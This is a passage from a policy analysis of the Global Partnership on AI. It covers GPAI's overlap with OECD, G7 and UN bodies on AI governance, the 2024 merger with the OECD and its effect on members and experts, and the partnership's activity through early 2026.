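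GPAI was slow to take this opportunity. The meeting in May led to a proposal for SAFE, a project on the safety of generative AI. The proposal still needed the Council's approval when the experts wrote their report that November, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The social media group had published its detection proposal within eight months because it already had an approved project, while a new project had to wait for the yearly plan. The governing bodies had agreed on a faster procedure by late 2023, but other institutions were already at work.

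Members' interests had also drifted from their official priorities. For a workshop in Montreal in September 2023, the organisers planned two tracks on generative AI and one on climate change, which was among GPAI's four priority themes. They cancelled the climate track because too few people were interested. The remaining teams proposed 44 initiatives, and five workshop projects appeared in the 2024 plan.

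That November, 28 countries at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit agreed to commission a report on the state of AI science. This was close to the job Canada and France had imagined for their Panel in 2018. The governments gave it to Bengio, a former co-chair of a GPAI working group, rather than to GPAI. Klein and Patrick thought a permanent scientific body was more likely to grow out of this report than out of GPAI. The critics have the better case on authority, because the host government knew GPAI well, had paid for several of its projects, and still set up something new.

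### More members

Wyckoff is right to treat the near-doubling of GPAI's membership as a diplomatic achievement. By 2022 six countries outside the OECD, among them Brazil, India and Senegal, had joined a body founded on the OECD's principles, while co-operation between governments was getting harder. This was a substantial gain for Canada and France, which wanted a broad group of countries to discuss AI on shared terms.

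GPAI membership is weak evidence of any effect on policy. A government could join by endorsing non-binding principles, without changing a law or using a GPAI report. Some members worked closely with the experts, but a seat on the Council does not show which ones did.

GPAI's membership had grown, but the growth stopped after November 2022, just as ChatGPT was pushing AI up governments' agendas. The membership condition that Klein and Patrick blame can't explain the halt, because it also applied throughout the years of growth. The new rule that members pay equal shares may have put some countries off, and so may doubts about GPAI's future once its hosting agreement was running out. By then, governments also had more places to discuss AI, including the British summit, which China attended.

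## Whether GPAI duplicated other bodies, and whether the merger was the remedy

GPAI duplicated some bodies much more than others. Its working groups covered many of the same topics as the OECD's own experts. GPAI preceded the other institutions in scientific assessment, and they later took on work it had left undone. It did not add another set of AI principles to those already competing, because it used the OECD's.

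### Two expert networks under one roof

The OECD launched its ONE AI network in 2020, the same year as GPAI, according to the OECD's timeline of its AI work. That year it also began a programme on work, innovation, productivity and skills, which Germany led and supported. By mid-2024 ONE AI had six groups and GPAI had four, and GPAI listed all of them in its concept note for the merger.

| GPAI working group | Nearest OECD work | Overlap in subject |
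|---|---|---|
| Data governance | ONE AI group on data and privacy | Close |
| Future of work | Programme on work, innovation, productivity and skills | Close |
| Responsible AI | ONE AI groups on risk and accountability, and on compute and climate | Partial |
| Innovation and commercialisation | Programme on work, innovation, productivity and skills | Partial |
| No counterpart | ONE AI groups on AI futures, AI incidents and an AI index | None |

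GPAI and the OECD could work on the same subject without duplicating each other. In principle, the OECD worked on policy and GPAI on practical tools. GPAI's data group spent much of its time on trials, such as a data trust for London cyclists, and its responsible AI experts wrote their report on AI's environmental footprint together with the OECD.

In practice the OECD also made tools. In his Brookings article, Wyckoff writes that the OECD, with ONE AI's help, produced a definition of AI, a classification scheme that underpinned risk management frameworks, and work on defining and tracking AI incidents. It was also collecting tools for problems such as biased training data. The definition is the most widely used of these. According to *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025), a study for the French think tank Ifri, the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States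 and the United Nations all use it in their laws or guidance. No GPAI product has comparable documented use.

The OECD was probably building its own programme all along, with governments supporting two networks from the start. Wyckoff says instead that the OECD "filled the vacuum" created by GPAI's confused mission, but the dates fit this poorly. The OECD published a framework for comparing trustworthy-AI tools in June 2021, only a year after GPAI's launch, and its classification scheme in February 2022. It must have begun at least the first before anyone could have judged GPAI a failure.

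Before the merger, 22 of the 28 countries in GPAI also belonged to the OECD. In 2024 Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States sat on both GPAI's Steering Committee and the bureau of the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, a committee of officials that the OECD had created in March 2022. GPAI's members acknowledged part of this overlap in the concept note, where they promised an end to "two separate but overlapping Secretariats".

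### Science at the summits and the UN

Governments at the United Kingdom's 2023 summit at Bletchley asked Bengio for a report on AI science, and the United Nations later set up a permanent body for the same job. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, traces the process in detail. In 2024, a UN advisory group recommended an independent scientific body and a policy forum. Member states endorsed both that September, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created them as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

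Klein and Patrick were therefore right that a standing scientific body would come from somewhere other than GPAI. They were only partly right about the route, since they expected it to grow out of the Bletchley report, whereas the panel came from the UN's own advisory group. This created a second scientific effort alongside Bengio's. If this is duplication, GPAI is hardly to blame, except that a successful GPAI might have made both efforts unnecessary.

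The UN has already repeated one of GPAI's early weaknesses by giving the Global Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. The forum therefore depends on voluntary contributions and on staff that other UN offices can spare. But the UN has universal membership, which GPAI never had. Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring every government together with the companies that build AI. By their count, 118 countries take part in none of the existing international initiatives.

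GPAI's relations with the G7 were more cooperative. Roberts and colleagues cite the Hiroshima Process as their example of a link between institutions that otherwise worked in isolation. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, GPAI and the OECD took part as guests. The OECD now also runs a framework through which AI developers report how they manage risk. The framework has reached its second version, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. A crowded field can work well when responsibilities are divided in this way, with the G7 supplying the political agreement and an organisation with permanent staff doing the follow-up.

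### Waste or useful redundancy

People who study AI governance disagree about whether overlap of this kind is a fault. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, an article for Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2024) considers the risks of "overlap and overcrowding" real. She wants each institution to find a niche, with formal mechanisms to coordinate them. She suggests roles for the AI summits, the EU, the Council of Europe and the UN, but none for GPAI, although she lists it among existing institutions. The omission is weak evidence because the article is short, but it does suggest that GPAI's niche was hard to see from outside.

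The opposing view rests on the idea of a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Klein and Patrick think this suits AI because different bodies can work on different problems at once, governments can choose a small group or a universal one depending on the issue, and cooperation can begin with voluntary agreements, without waiting years for a treaty. They accept that the arrangement has drawbacks, since nobody is responsible for closing gaps or removing duplication, and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another.

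Roberts and colleagues call the existing arrangement a "weak" regime complex because its members mostly work separately. They think this does harm where governments need one authoritative text, as with AI principles, but they accept separation elsewhere. Diplomats who negotiate limits on autonomous weapons, for example, have little need to coordinate with engineers who write risk standards for businesses. Roberts and colleagues recommend strengthening and connecting existing bodies before creating new ones, and they suggest the OECD as a stopgap source of expert advice.

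*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which Wyckoff co-wrote, takes the most favourable view of duplication. It compares AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another path if one connection fails. The paper accepts that some initiatives will repeat others' work, but argues that this creates "natural experiments", in which some efforts do better than expected and others fail.

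GPAI's history gives this argument some support, since the OECD kept producing definitions and tools while GPAI's experts were arguing with governments about their mission. But a backup is most useful when it doesn't have the same weaknesses as the original, and these two bodies shared a host, a set of principles, most of their members and a limited supply of experts. Wyckoff himself writes that the OECD's practical record attracted experts who wanted their work to have an effect, so the OECD's network may have succeeded partly by drawing experts away from GPAI.

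The complaint about waste is therefore strongest for GPAI and the OECD. It is much weaker for GPAI and the G7, because they did different things, and for GPAI and the UN, because the UN reaches countries that GPAI never did. The merger at least dealt with the right pair, although an expiring contract forced the decision.

### A decision against a deadline

GPAI's members spent 2023 negotiating a new hosting agreement because the existing one was due to end that December. The talks failed, for reasons not given in GPAI's concept note. Members agreed to extend the existing agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and at the December summit in New Delhi they backed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future.

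At the same summit, the ministers declared that they were dedicated to strengthening GPAI's "unique and independent identity". India, the host, had wanted this, and its official Kavita Bhatia had argued for it two months earlier.

The working group began with 18 members and met five times between January and May. On 7 March it gave the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its governing structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. The options did not include staying at the OECD as a separate partnership, the arrangement that members had just failed to renew. The Council chose the joint body the same day.

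By then fewer than four months remained before the extension ran out. To leave the OECD, members would have had to find a new host, agree on funding and hire staff in that time, or ask for another extension. Staying may have been right on its merits, but the deadline also made it much easier than leaving.

Members argued over the details until the last week of June. The Executive Council approved a draft on 4 June on condition that it said more about the role of the expert centres. One member, unnamed in the note, then asked for clearer wording on equal treatment and control of the budget. The Council approved the final text on 26 June. Ministers had until 28 June to comment, and silence counted as approval.

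In the declaration they issued at their New Delhi meeting on 3 and 4 July, the ministers recalled GPAI's commitment to an independent identity and, three paragraphs later, announced its integrated partnership with the OECD (GPAI, 2024). The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries across six continents in the partnership.

India presented this as a success in Press Information Bureau's *GPAI members come to a consensus about the future vision of GPAI* (2024), a government release. As chair, India had reason to stress agreement. The GPAI name and the promise of equal treatment preserved part of what Bhatia had asked for, but a body that operates under the OECD's rules of procedure bears little resemblance to the World Health Organization, which she had used as a comparison.

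Canada and France had the most formal control to lose because they held the old hosting contract. Their centres survived, each with a seat on the new Steering Group, and CEIMIA has praised the arrangement. Its support has some weight because the merger reduced its authority, but CEIMIA also depends on staying in the partnership.

### Equal members, less independent experts

"Equal footing" means that the joint body may not treat OECD and non-OECD members differently in any of its work. All members decide by consensus on projects, new members and observers. The OECD was also arranging for citizens of all member countries to be eligible for jobs in the secretariat. These guarantees are substantial for the six members outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), because consensus lets each of them block a decision.

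The guarantees have limits, since the partnership approves its own budget but the OECD's members then adopt it as part of the OECD's overall budget. The merger also made GPAI more of a rich countries' group. All 16 countries it added were OECD members, so the share of countries from outside the OECD fell from 21% to 14%. Roberts and colleagues warn that some governments may ignore expert advice from an organisation they consider predominantly European.

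The experts gave up more in the merger. Under the old rules, they alone were responsible for the text of their reports. Now the secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and sends it for comments to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary, the main meeting of member governments. The secretariat writes the full report in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary must approve the text by consensus before it can appear with the GPAI and OECD logos. Experts' representatives attend the Plenary as observers, and the new Steering Group makes no decisions.

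Experts who want to publish without this approval can use the separate, unfunded "affiliated" brand. They must notify the members, who have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand.

Under the new rules, a single government could stop a report like GPAI's 2023 proposal on detecting AI-generated content from appearing under GPAI's name. The experts could still publish it under the affiliated brand, but they would have to find their own funding and would not have the members' endorsement.

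A good argument for the merger is that governments had never felt that GPAI's work belonged to them, and a ministry is more likely to use a report it has helped shape and formally approved. Wyckoff expects the merger to give GPAI's work a direct path into OECD policy recommendations, and points out that the OECD has had formal arrangements for consulting outside groups since 2008. But consensus among more than 40 governments favours reports that offend none of them, so the merger also left GPAI's experts less free to tell governments something unwelcome in GPAI's name.

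### The joint body since 2024

Equal treatment has held up well in the partnership's leadership, where it is easiest to observe. Serbia and Slovakia co-chaired the Belgrade summit in December 2024, according to the declaration GPAI (2024) issued there. Singapore and Korea chaired the next Council meeting on record, in New Delhi in February 2026. Serbia and Singapore are not OECD members.

Expansion has been slower. The OECD had hoped to attract developing and emerging economies, and in February 2025 de Roucy-Rochegonde reported that the Paris AI summit that month was expected to bring new GPAI members from the Global South. No country joined that year. The first new members after the merger were Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income countries, which joined in February 2026 and raised the total to 46 countries plus the EU.

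Saudi Arabia's admission also raises doubts about the membership conditions. In Belgrade the ministers had reaffirmed individual liberty and democracy among their shared values, and the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* says applicants must show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights". The existing members admitted an absolute monarchy by consensus, so they evidently apply these conditions loosely. Klein and Patrick's worry that the OECD principles would limit GPAI's growth therefore looks less serious, but membership is also a weaker sign of shared values.

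The work programme since the merger suggests that the OECD's AI work absorbed GPAI's. In their February 2026 statement, the co-chairs list GPAI's key projects, which include a database of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, the Hiroshima reporting framework, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a toolkit for governments developing AI policies (GPAI, 2026). The database and the catalogue carry the OECD.AI name, and none of the products carries GPAI's. One project, on farming and other priority sectors, returns to a subject that GPAI's experts had studied before the merger.

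Publications follow the same pattern. The OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* in September 2026 in its own series of AI papers. The paper lists the OECD as author and GPAI as a subject keyword, so a reader could easily miss that GPAI still exists. It draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors to examine how they develop, use and govern AI agents. Its timely subject is evidence that the joint body can keep up with the technology.

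The two expert networks now form one community of more than 500 people, over three times GPAI's old total, but they may still duplicate each other's work. Under the concept note, the secretariat had to look for gaps and duplication among the groups, yet the OECD's AI website still lists "Data Governance" separately from "AI, Data & Privacy", and "Future of Work" separately from the older programme on work and skills. This list may be out of date. If it reflects how the experts work, the merger has put the overlapping groups in one organisation without combining them.

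The centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo are still active, but their role is narrower than before the merger. The OECD now describes them as supporting "testing, piloting and scaling projects", and their update to ministers in February 2026 covered pilots, challenges and work with young people. This brings GPAI closer to the division of labour that governments wanted from the beginning.

Ministers praised the merger at that meeting, but their governments had already agreed to it. They credited GPAI with bringing technical developments to policymakers' attention, but the co-chairs' statement names no law or policy that changed as a result. The meeting also produced no joint declaration, although the concept note had envisaged one for each annual Council. OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists none after Belgrade. A statement by two chairs is easier to issue than a declaration that every government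 must accept, and agreement may have become harder to reach.

American participation is the largest uncertainty. Nextgov's *US withdraws from the Open Government Partnership* (2026) reports that the United States left that voluntary body, which it had helped create, in early 2026, after withdrawing from 66 other international organisations. In its withdrawal letter, the United States objected to any body that erodes national sovereignty, although the Open Government Partnership, like GPAI, creates no legal obligations. The OECD still lists the United States as a GPAI member, but this may only mean that it chose to stay in the OECD, since the merger automatically made every OECD country a member.
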